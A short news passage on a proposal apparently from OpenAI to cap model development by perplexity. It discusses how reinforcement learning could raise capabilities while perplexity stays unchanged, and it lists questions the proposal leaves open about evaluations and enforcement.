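A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning instead. The model might become much better at writing software or running experiments while its perplexity stayed the same. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from teaching models to reason step by step.

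This is presumably one reason OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Those evaluations would have to catch most of the progress that perplexity misses. OpenAI has not said which evaluations it would use, what score would require a developer to stop, who would enforce the limits, or what part governments would play.
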